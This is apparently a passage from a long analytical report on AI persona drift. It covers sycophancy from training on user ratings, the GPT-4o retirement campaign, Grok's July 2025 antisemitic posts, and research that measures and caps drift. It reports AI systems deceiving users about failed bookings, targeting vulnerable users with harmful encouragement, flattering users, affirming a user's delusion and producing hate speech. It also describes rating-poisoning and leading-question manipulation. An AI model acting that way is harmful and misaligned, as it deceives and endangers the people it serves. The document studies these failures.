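OpenAI could have expected training on user ratings to cause trouble. Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a study in which they repeatedly trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Most experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already undergone safety training. Other language models played the users, who wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky choice or an opinion on politics.

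The team first had every simulated user reward bad behavior, such as encouragement to take drugs. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use. In the booking conversations, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors and could not see what had happened.

In a second, more realistic experiment, only 2% of the users seeking emotional support rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart from what they revealed about themselves, and it encouraged harmful behaviour only in the vulnerable 2%. Because everyone else got appropriate answers, a developer looking at typical conversations would have seen nothing wrong.

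The obvious remedies did not work well. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful encouragement, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and in the 2% experiment they showed no difference from the original model. Passing a general sycophancy test therefore does not rule out flattery aimed at a small group of users.

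This study shows what a model can learn from ratings, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers told the simulated users what to reward, and in the main version of the 2% experiment, the descriptions of vulnerable users included a hint that they were gullible. The result held without that hint, but real people are less consistent than characters written for an experiment.

Meta's experiment with heart reactions used real people, and the changes were much milder. The version that Han and colleagues trained most heavily on hearts lost 16% of its helpfulness score. Because hearts are so rare, it gained only about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The version trained less heavily on hearts lost about 4% in helpfulness, and its true gain in hearts could be from under 1% to about 19%. Safety scores fell for both versions.

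Meta had a commercial reason to choose hearts, because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. But the model that predicted hearts was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a more flattering persona is especially risky because people often bring up personal troubles. Meta's trial measured hearts and tone rather than sycophancy, so it cannot show whether the advice got worse.

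Neither study measured a single user's influence, but Hillel and colleagues found that a few hundred ratings from one user could make small open models accept a false claim in multiple-choice tests. The effect depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings rather than their share of the total, so adding thousands of honest ones did not cancel it out. It was much weaker when the models answered in their own words, except in a coding task. In one trial, the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers even though malicious ratings made up half of the 10,000 examples. The team did not test commercial systems, which may have other defences.

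Nothing in OpenAI's explanations suggests that anyone manipulated the ratings in April. A mild preference shared by many honest users better explains the update, and limiting each account's influence would not have removed that preference.

### Were users' ratings really to blame?

Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that people's preference for agreeable answers explains less of models' sycophancy than many researchers think.

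In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested released copies of three open models from each stage of training. They measured whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions and protected users' self-image when giving personal advice. After training on example answers alone, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data probably matter more than users' preferences.

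This does not rule out user ratings as a cause of the April change. Yang and colleagues explain where a model's usual level of sycophancy comes from, whereas OpenAI was explaining a sudden jump between two versions of the same model. A model can learn most of its flattery from example answers and still become noticeably more sycophantic when the developer adds a new reward. The three models were also small and learned from published datasets, not from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by users of a live product. OpenAI's models may differ in other ways too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier finding of sycophancy in models fresh from pre-training did not hold for OpenAI's models.

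In the second study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the preferences themselves, using three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. They measured how often people chose the more agreeable answer, minus how often they chose the less agreeable one. The margins were modest, at 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

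The margin of 8.6 points came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers. It rose to 23.4 points when users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships. For the same kind of claim, the margin was −2.3 points in a dataset designed to study diverse values, with annotators from five countries. The Arena margin was also higher for high-stakes claims (16.3 points) than for low-stakes ones (7.8 points). Users' votes may therefore favour agreement most where a candid answer matters most. This fits Shapira and colleagues' suggestion about people rating answers to their own questions, but the datasets differ in too many ways to confirm it.

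Bhattacharjee and colleagues also produced some sycophancy without user ratings by training a small model with an automated grader that rewarded values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose grader played those values down. The researchers picked values that seemed likely to cause problems, so the result shows only that a developer's well-meant instructions can have this effect.

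Their last experiment is relevant to ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI said had made sycophancy worse in some cases. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. This casts some doubt on one of OpenAI's remedies, giving users more ways to customise ChatGPT. Customisation lets people avoid a default persona they dislike, but each user could also end up with their own flattering chatbot in place of the shared one.

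Sycophancy remains common, although rates vary widely. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested how often 17 models reversed their stance and found rates from 5.3% for Gemini-3-Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B. Newer models are not always less sycophantic. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

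Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. They also had 1,500 people make decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The standard chatbot favoured arguments for whatever the person was already inclined to do. It still brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, apparently because it also gave them useful information. People found a deliberately more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable.

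That last result makes it harder to say that OpenAI merely gave users what they wanted. People may approve of one flattering reply without wanting a flattering chatbot, and a thumbs-up records only their approval of the reply. However, the experiment used short conversations about set tasks, and people who talk to a chatbot every day about their troubles may want something different.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

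A few months later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users who wanted to keep GPT-4o's persona protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, but GPT-4o still had a reputation for pleasing people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

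*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first days of the campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One user called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". Many users also objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were almost twice as likely as others to demand rights or a say in the decision.

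OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates its appeal, because most users were not paying subscribers and could not choose it. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% still meant hundreds of thousands of people.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found that the retirement set off the campaign's largest wave of posts. It counted 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. The accounts are a tiny and unusually committed share of ChatGPT's users, so these figures describe the campaigners rather than GPT-4o's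 users in general.

Shortly before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people were trying to preserve the persona themselves. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers could still use GPT-4o through the company's API. However, Wu notes that OpenAI removed the version matching the later ChatGPT model from the API four days after the retirement, and that the newest fixed copy dates from November 2024. Anyone rebuilding a lost companion with that copy would be using an older model.

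Users publicly persuaded OpenAI to bring the old model back. Their campaign changed what ChatGPT offered, but it did not cause drift, because the company made the decision and the users' influence did not come through training data, ratings or retrieval. The campaigners were a fairly small group, but they also helped shape the persona that everyone else met. OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, along with new controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

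Public argument is a better way for users to influence a persona than thumbs-up ratings, because the company can hear their reasons and refuse. But it favours the people who care most, and the persona may be part of why they care. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This danger is real, but it does not discredit the whole campaign, because losing a working tool without notice is an ordinary reason to complain. People's strong attachment to a model is good evidence that removing it will hurt them, but not that the model was good for them.

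### Responsibility when no user meant harm

Yang and colleagues note that people have linked sycophancy to reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, and that these cases led to lawsuits against OpenAI. Anyone making a claim about the April update alone would have to trace an injury to a version that was in use for less than a week.

The users who rated answers before April bear almost no blame for what followed. They pressed thumbs-up to say they liked a reply, not to ask the company to treat strangers the same way, and they couldn't see how much their ratings counted or what effect they had. They resemble the people whose private messages were used to train Lee Luda more than the trolls who dictated slurs to Tay.

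People sometimes share responsibility for harm even when each contributes very little, as drivers do for a city's dirty air. But drivers know that exhaust adds up, and they have some idea of how to produce less. A person rating a chatbot usually doesn't know how the company uses ratings or what a more responsible rating would look like. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users saw sycophancy as something users create together, while many others thought it was a deliberate business decision. If companies explained clearly what ratings do, users would have a modest duty to rate honestly. Most probably already do, and honest ratings were enough to cause the trouble in April.

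OpenAI did not mean any harm either, so the charge against it is carelessness. That charge is fairly strong because the company's own specification discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk, published research had shown that training on ratings could encourage it, and its testers had noticed something odd. OpenAI could have given ratings less weight, tested for flattery or delayed the release, and no user could do any of these things.

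Matthias's responsibility gap does not apply here, because OpenAI could foresee that rewarding approval might produce flattery, even if it could not predict each flattering answer. Meta's case is harder, since few people would have guessed that rewarding a chatbot for hearts would make it keep saying goodbye. Yet Meta found the habit by comparing versions of the chatbot and reading their replies. Developers who cannot predict how ratings will change a model can still check for unwanted changes before releasing it to everyone.

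The users who campaigned for GPT-4o knew what they were asking for, so they are responsible for their demand in a way that the April raters were not. But OpenAI made the decision to bring the model back, and it knew more about the risks than those users did. According to Wu, OpenAI listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Yet it kept the restored model available to paying subscribers until February 2026. OpenAI had decent reasons, including the distress that the sudden removal had caused, but it cannot pass responsibility for the known risks to the people who asked for the model's return.

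## Grok's antisemitic posts and what it read on X (July 2025)

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X, praised Hitler, insulted Jews and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain. ChatGPT's flattery had come from training, but xAI said Grok changed overnight without new training, because an update restored old instructions telling it to match the tone of the posts it was answering. The update explains much of what happened that day, but Grok had posted an antisemitic conspiracy theory before it went live.

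### From a screenshot to praise of Hitler

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". xAI released a further update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m. the next day, about 16 hours later. These times come from xAI's main account of the incident, *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th*.

The best-known thread began with an innocent question. A user showed Grok a screenshot of a woman and asked who she was. Grok named her as Cindy Steinberg, claimed that she was celebrating the deaths of white children in recent floods in Texas, and added a catchphrase that neo-Nazis use about Jewish surnames. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traces what appears to be the same video to 2021, four years before the floods. An X account in Steinberg's name had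 posted cruel comments about the dead children, but it was a troll account, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

Gizmodo's *'Round Them Up'* recounts how users then built on Grok's answers. Some asked what it had meant about the surname, and Grok explained the catchphrase. One asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. Another asked what Hitler would do, and Grok approvingly described camps. Far-right users joined in and asked for more Jewish names. CBS News reported that Grok several times admitted misidentifying the woman and then returned to the false story, sometimes in the same conversation. Other users got it to write rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a liberal commentator, who said he was thinking of suing X.

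That evening xAI said it was removing the posts and had taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The Grok team apologized more fully late on Friday 11 July for "the horrific behavior that many experienced", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

### The instructions that came back

xAI said the fault was in code that prepares Grok's input on X, not in the language model. The update caused this code to add eleven instructions that the company had stopped using. Several were harmless, such as one to reply in the language of the post. xAI blamed three others. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post in its response, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

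The company says it identified these lines through ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see which removal stops the fault. It also reran the posts and threads that had triggered the fault to check that the fix worked. These are the right kind of tests, and they are far better evidence than anything Microsoft offered about Tay. But xAI didn't publish the results, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each line mattered.

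Grok reads the earlier posts in a thread before it replies, so an instruction to match the thread's tone can make it copy hateful posts. xAI concluded that the instruction had led Grok to follow earlier posts, "including any unsavory posts", when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

### How a thread feeds on itself

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) explains that Grok's replies stay in the thread where users tagged it, so it reads them along with the other posts the next time someone tags it there. In the Steinberg thread, Grok's first answer introduced the surname, so users asked about it. Grok's explanation then gave them "this problem" to ask about. By the time anyone mentioned a historical figure, the thread contained several hostile posts, including some by Grok.

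In a simple model, such a loop grows if Grok's replies are harsher than the posts they answer and dies out if they are milder. Suppose each user copies the tone of Grok's last reply, and Grok's next reply is *g* times as harsh as the post it answers. A thread that starts at harshness 2 on some scale will reach 2 × *g*ⁿ after *n* replies. After five replies, harshness falls to about 0.7 if *g* is 0.8 and rises to about 5 if *g* is 1.2. The numbers are invented and real users are less predictable, but an instruction to match tone pushes *g* up towards 1, and an instruction not to fear giving offence may push it higher.

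There is some evidence that language models exaggerate what they imitate. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which models imitated particular social media users. Without examples of a user's posts, the models wrote few toxic replies. With examples, they wrote more, and most models' replies tended to be more toxic than that user's typical post. Because the models were playing a role, the result is more relevant to a bot told to match tone than to an ordinary assistant.

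Other chatbots also mirror their users. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) examined conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbots. On all five, more toxic users got more toxic replies, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Subject matter may explain part of this, since a conversation about a violent crime can raise both the user's and the chatbot's toxicity scores even if neither is copying the other.

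Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025 for *@GrokSet*, the largest source on Grok's behavior on X. Software flagged only 366 of Grok's replies as toxic, or 0.09%. The researchers read these replies and found that few were unprompted. In most cases, users had asked Grok to play a foul-mouthed character, or had sworn at Grok and it had sworn back. When users merely baited Grok, it usually deflected with a joke.

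This suggests that trolling alone seldom made Grok abusive. However, the software flagged no attacks on people's identity, even though the period included 8 July, so it missed the kind of post that matters most here. xAI had deleted many of those posts before anyone could collect them, and antisemitism without swear words is hard for such software to detect.

Deleting a post stops Grok from rereading it in its thread, but doesn't remove what people have said about it elsewhere. When users asked Grok 4 its surname, it found the viral meme "MechaHitler", according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). Users didn't need to be rude to Grok to get this answer. xAI had released Grok 4 only on 9 July, so within days its predecessor's words had become an apparent fact about the new version.

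### What xAI had already seen

xAI had already had problems with Grok's instructions. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes, and it also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, started publishing Grok's prompts, and promised measures to stop employees from changing them without review.

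The July update bypassed that promise by changing Grok's instructions through code that added text to the prompt. It also exposed a weakness in publishing prompts. Reporters who read the published version in early July could see some new lines about political correctness and the media, but they could not know about the old instructions until xAI described them.

Grok had earlier told a user that right-wing political violence in the US had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Gold's *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot* reported that Musk called this a "major fail", although Grok had cited government sources. On 21 June, Musk asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok, meaning things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek found many false claims among the replies, such as that second-hand smoke isn't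 real and that Michelle Obama is a man. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reported that others suggested Holocaust denial.

These replies probably did not cause the events of 8 July. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* describes a plan for a new model to rewrite the training data and for xAI to then retrain on the result. That would have been hard to finish in 17 days, and Grok 3 was still answering on X when the trouble began. The request matters more as a warning. Musk had invited these users to contribute to the persona and got Holocaust denial within days, so xAI had little excuse for being surprised by what Grok might find if it copied the tone of X. The invitation was also public encouragement, but the law on encouragement concerns legal wrongs, which most falsehoods are not.

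### Three explanations

The timing supports xAI's claim that old code was to blame. The worst posts came on 8 July, while the update was live, and Grok's answers changed sharply after the shutdown. On the morning of 9 July, The Forward asked Grok the question it had earlier answered with Hitler, and it suggested Nelson Mandela. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of the old instructions, because by then xAI had also removed a newer line from the published prompt and, by its own account, started blocking hate speech before Grok could post it.

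The newer line told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Wired's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) dates the line to Sunday 6 July, while a programmer told Fortune (2025) it was Monday. xAI removed it on Tuesday. The company's technical explanation doesn't list this line among the causes, which is odd because it closely resembles the older line about not being afraid to offend.

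The update cannot explain one of Grok's posts. Over the weekend, a user remarked that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know". When a second person asked what there was to know, Grok's answer included "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity". Someone then asked whether a particular group in Hollywood was responsible for these themes, and Grok said yes, Jewish executives. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* sets out the exchange. Wired dates the reply to Sunday, and Axios quotes one on the same theme from Saturday. Both days fall before the faulty update, and Saturday would also be before the "politically incorrect" line was added. The loop was operating here too, because the last question built on Grok's own previous answer.

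Musk gave a different explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This fits the Hitler exchange and the accounts with names like "Aryan Awakening" that kept asking Grok leading questions. It doesn't fit the first reply about Steinberg, since the user had only asked who someone was. It also doesn't explain why Grok had become so compliant, which xAI attributed to its own instructions.

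Critics said Grok had made antisemitic remarks that users hadn't asked for, which was true of the Steinberg reply. Engadget wrote that Grok had made Nazi references in some cases "without being prompted", although every reply had a prompt, because Grok answers on X when someone tags it. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, of the American Immigration Council, blamed "the prompts Musk put in a few days ago". Others blamed Grok's training data, which included posts from X.

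The best independent evidence on the published prompts comes from the New York Times, whose tests are described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's developer interface, using prompts the company had published on different dates. When asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt and named the left under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, although it still leaned left on some social issues. Grok had no thread to copy or crowd to please in these tests, so xAI's prompts can tilt the persona by themselves. But a tilt on taxes or political violence is much milder than praising Hitler, and the Times could not test the old instructions in their original setting.

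The record best fits a combined explanation in which the published prompt had already made Grok more likely to say offensive things, and the old instructions then made it copy the posts around it. Outsiders can't judge whether training on X posts also contributed, because Grok could have picked up the surname catchphrase either in training or from posts it had just read.

### What came from users and what came from xAI

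| What Grok posted | What the user had asked | Was the faulty update live? | What users contributed | What xAI contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That Jewish executives were behind "subversive" films | Whether "a particular group" was responsible | No | A leading question | The model and that weekend's instructions |
| The catchphrase about a Jewish surname | Who a woman in a picture was | Yes | A troll account and an old meme | Instructions to match tone and not fear giving offence |
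| Praise of Hitler | Which historical figure could deal with "this problem" | Yes | A leading question and hostile posts in the thread | The same instructions |
| "MechaHitler" as Grok 4's surname | What its surname was | No | Jokes about the earlier posts | A model that searched the internet to learn about itself |

The person who asked about the screenshot did nothing wrong. Whoever ran the Steinberg account is to blame for inventing a cruel woman with a Jewish name to make people angry, but could hardly have known that Grok would present her as real. The users who steered Grok towards Hitler did so deliberately, like the people who dictated slurs to Tay. But they supplied only the direction and Grok composed the words, so more of the responsibility falls on the company whose instructions shaped those words.

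xAI's claim that the instructions returned by accident does count for something. It makes the change drift, and shared drift at that, since it reached people like the one who only wanted to know who a woman was. The reply about Hollywood was probably drift too, even if xAI's new line encouraged it, because that line allowed only well-substantiated claims, and a conspiracy theory about Jews is not one.

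xAI may have been careless even if it restored the old instructions by accident. It wrote them, kept them where an update could switch them back on, and released that update two months after promising tighter control over Grok's prompt. At least one of the restored lines, about not blindly deferring to mainstream media, closely resembles wording that Fortune found in the prompt from May, which suggests the instructions weren't left over from a forgotten experiment. The company says that it tests Grok against the range of people found on X before releasing changes, but it hasn't said whether it tested the 7 July update this way. Either the tests missed a problem that users found within hours, or xAI didn't follow its own procedure.

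xAI gave "increased abusive usage" as the reason for switching Grok off, in the same statement that traced the fault to its own code. Both things were true on the day. But users abused Grok before and after 8 July, and xAI could change the instructions while no user could. As on Tay's first day, the abuse came from the public that the company had chosen to connect its bot to, and this time the company owned the platform as well.

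### Changing the prompt again

xAI deleted the old instructions and published a new prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes the main changes. Early in July xAI had told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and the new wording extended this to X users. That was a sensible correction, since a bot that distrusts newspapers but not strangers' posts will tend to lean on the posts. The prompt also allowed Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a political question. It still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, but now asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

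A different retrieval problem appeared within days. On subjects such as abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict, Grok 4 often searched X for Musk's own posts before answering, although nothing in its prompt told it to. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) gives Willison's explanation that the model has the information that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI, and so uses Musk's opinions to guide its own. Grok did not search for Musk's posts when asked for the best type of mango. Musk, a single X user, was shaping the persona that everyone else encountered, apparently without trying to.

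On 15 July xAI added lines to Grok's prompt to deal with both problems. It told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". For questions about Grok itself, xAI wrote that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and told the model to avoid searching. It later added "even when asked", presumably because users had asked Grok to search anyway.

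These lines address the right problem, because they tell Grok not to base its identity on what people post about it. But a prompt is easy to rewrite, and xAI kept changing its mind about this one. According to the Times, the company restored an earlier prompt permitting "politically incorrect" answers that same day, a week after withdrawing it.

### Governments and later tests

Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, according to Reuters reports that NPR cited. In the United States, a bipartisan group of 14 senators and two representatives wrote to Musk on 21 July. Their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) states that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. They asked whether xAI had run its usual tests before the May and July updates, whether it had seen any warning signs, and whether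 it planned a version of Grok in which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug".

Ground News, which summarises other outlets' stories, mentions a 2025 French investigation into Holocaust denial by Grok and a January 2026 European Union investigation into whether xAI was complying with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. By then xAI also faced anger over sexualised images Grok had made of real people, which led to lawsuits.

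The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six leading models and published the results that same month. ADL (2026) drew on more than 25,000 chats and used both human and AI evaluators. Tom's Guide reported that Grok came last with 21 points out of 100 and Anthropic's Claude came first with 80. The score is not a pure measure of antisemitism, because it also covers anti-Zionist and other extremist content, and people disagree about where criticism of Zionism becomes prejudice. The test chats also don't recreate a hostile thread on X. Still, xAI had insisted that the July fault was independent of the underlying model, and a score this low six months after the company deleted the old instructions suggests that the model had never resisted them much.

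## Drift without an attack: measuring persona change in conversation

Many of the people who goaded Grok on 8 July wanted a vile answer, but a persona can also drift while someone is looking for comfort after a bad week or working through a long coding job. Several research teams measured this kind of drift in 2026 and found that ordinary conversation can move a model well away from its usual manner, although the size of the change depends heavily on the method of measurement.

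### Asking the same questions twice

The simplest measure needs no access to the model's inner workings. A tester asks the model a few fixed questions, called probes, before a conversation begins, and asks them again partway through. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The drift on each question is then

drift = 1 − cos(answer before, answer during),

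where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Drift is 0 if the lists point the same way, and it grows as the answers diverge.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this invented example uses two to keep the arithmetic short. The cosine is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by the product of the two lists' vector lengths. Every list here has a vector length of 5, so the divisor is always 25.

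| Probe | Before | During | Cosine | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is your name? | (4, 3) | (4, 3) | 25/25 = 1.00 | 0.00 |
| How do you feel about mistakes? | (5, 0) | (4, 3) | 20/25 = 0.80 | 0.20 |
| What is your favourite book? | (3, 4) | (5, 0) | 15/25 = 0.60 | 0.40 |

The average drift is 0.20. Some of that may be noise, because a model rarely words an answer the same way twice, so the tester should also put the probes to two fresh chats. If those answers differ by 0.05 on average, only about 0.15 of the drift is left to explain. The measure also doesn't show the direction of the change, so a model that has become more candid can get the same score as one that has become more flattering.

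*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) used this measure on models playing people who seek advice, with probes about each character's concerns, emotions and motivation. It compared an ordinary transcript with one that marked each line as the model's own or its partner's. Marking the lines lowered average drift by up to 0.042 and had a much larger effect on "echoing", in which a model slips into its partner's role. Human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the ordinary transcript, depending on which models were talking, and in none with the marked one. Some drift therefore comes from how software presents the conversation to the model, which users don't control.

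### Finding the Assistant Axis

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers who can read these activations can measure drift without asking the model anything. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* with three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They looked for a direction in the activations that separates the default assistant from other characters.

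1. They listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They asked the model the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
2. They asked the model the same questions as itself, with a neutral system prompt or none.
3. They used another model to find the answers that had not taken on the assigned role, and discarded them.
4. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers, which gave an average for each role and one for the default assistant.
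5. They subtracted the average of all the roles from the average for the default assistant. The result is the Assistant Axis.

The team averages the model's activations over each reply and measures how far that average extends along the axis. This gives one number per reply, and a falling number means the model is moving away from its default persona.

The axis seems to measure something real. The team got a similar direction when it used a standard statistical method to find the main way the roles differ, without specifying which one was the assistant. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, and ghosts and bards were at the other. Pushing Qwen away from the assistant end also changed how it identified itself. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, but after the push it answered that it was Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years'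 experience. Still, this is one useful scale among several possible ones. *Many Are My Names* (2026) measures personas along a similar axis and warns against treating it as the unique direction for the assistant.

### Why some conversations moved the models further

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in four kinds of conversation, running 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long. The models stayed close to their default persona when helping with coding and writing, but moved much further from it in therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern held for all three models tested, whichever of three other models played the user.

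Across 15,000 of the users' messages, the content of a message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. This suggests that the models were responding mostly to the user's latest message, and less to their own earlier position on the axis. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept them near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular literary voice moved them away. This is probably because a consultant's manner suits a checklist, while a question about inner experience calls for a character who has one, but the experiments do not test this explanation.

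If the latest message matters most, ordinary requests should bring the persona back to normal, and they did in one case. The team told Qwen to play a broker who helps with insider trading, and it gave unethical advice. After the user asked enough ordinary how-to questions, Qwen returned to its normal range and refused the next harmful request in half of the trials.

Distance from the assistant persona is a warning sign of harm, not a measure of it. The further a model's first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered a harmful question next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the "angel" and "demon" personas were about equally far from that end, and the demon gave more harmful answers. The worst examples came from conversations in which the simulated user wasn't attacking the model. One simulated user came to believe that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that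 their family was worried. Qwen told the user they were "touching the edges of something real". A real person in that state would be no more to blame for the drift than the people who rated ChatGPT's answers before April 2025.

Users might cope better if they could see the change. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested this with 246 people and a small Llama model. Participants who saw a chart of how strongly the model was expressing six traits, including empathy and sycophancy, predicted and judged its behaviour better than those who saw only the chat. A chart that updated every turn helped more than a fixed one. Both gains were modest (about a third of a standard deviation).

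### Limiting movement along the axis

Lu and colleagues also tried to stop the models from moving too far, using a method they call activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis, τ. If the activations fall below τ, the method adds just enough of the assistant direction to bring them back to τ. If τ is 10, for example, capping adds 3 to a model at 7 and leaves a model at 12 unchanged. The team set τ close to the default assistant's average position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

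Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts designed to draw the model into a harmful persona. At the best setting, it did not reduce overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In replays of the troubling conversations, the capped models were still supportive but encouraged users to turn to other people. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports a follow-up on one conversation, in which capping Qwen only while it wrote its own replies kept it near the assistant end.

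These results are promising, but capping may impair the models more than the tests show. The team chose the best setting using the same kinds of tests that it reports, and none of them measured whether a capped model can still write good fiction or play a character a user has created. A 60% cut also leaves many failures, because such prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time on the unmodified models. None of the three models was among the most advanced, and capping requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Grok.

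### ContextEcho: personal questions in the middle of a coding job

Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to their default persona while coding, but *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports drift in long coding sessions. The results are compatible because Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask the model personal questions, such as its favourite programming language.

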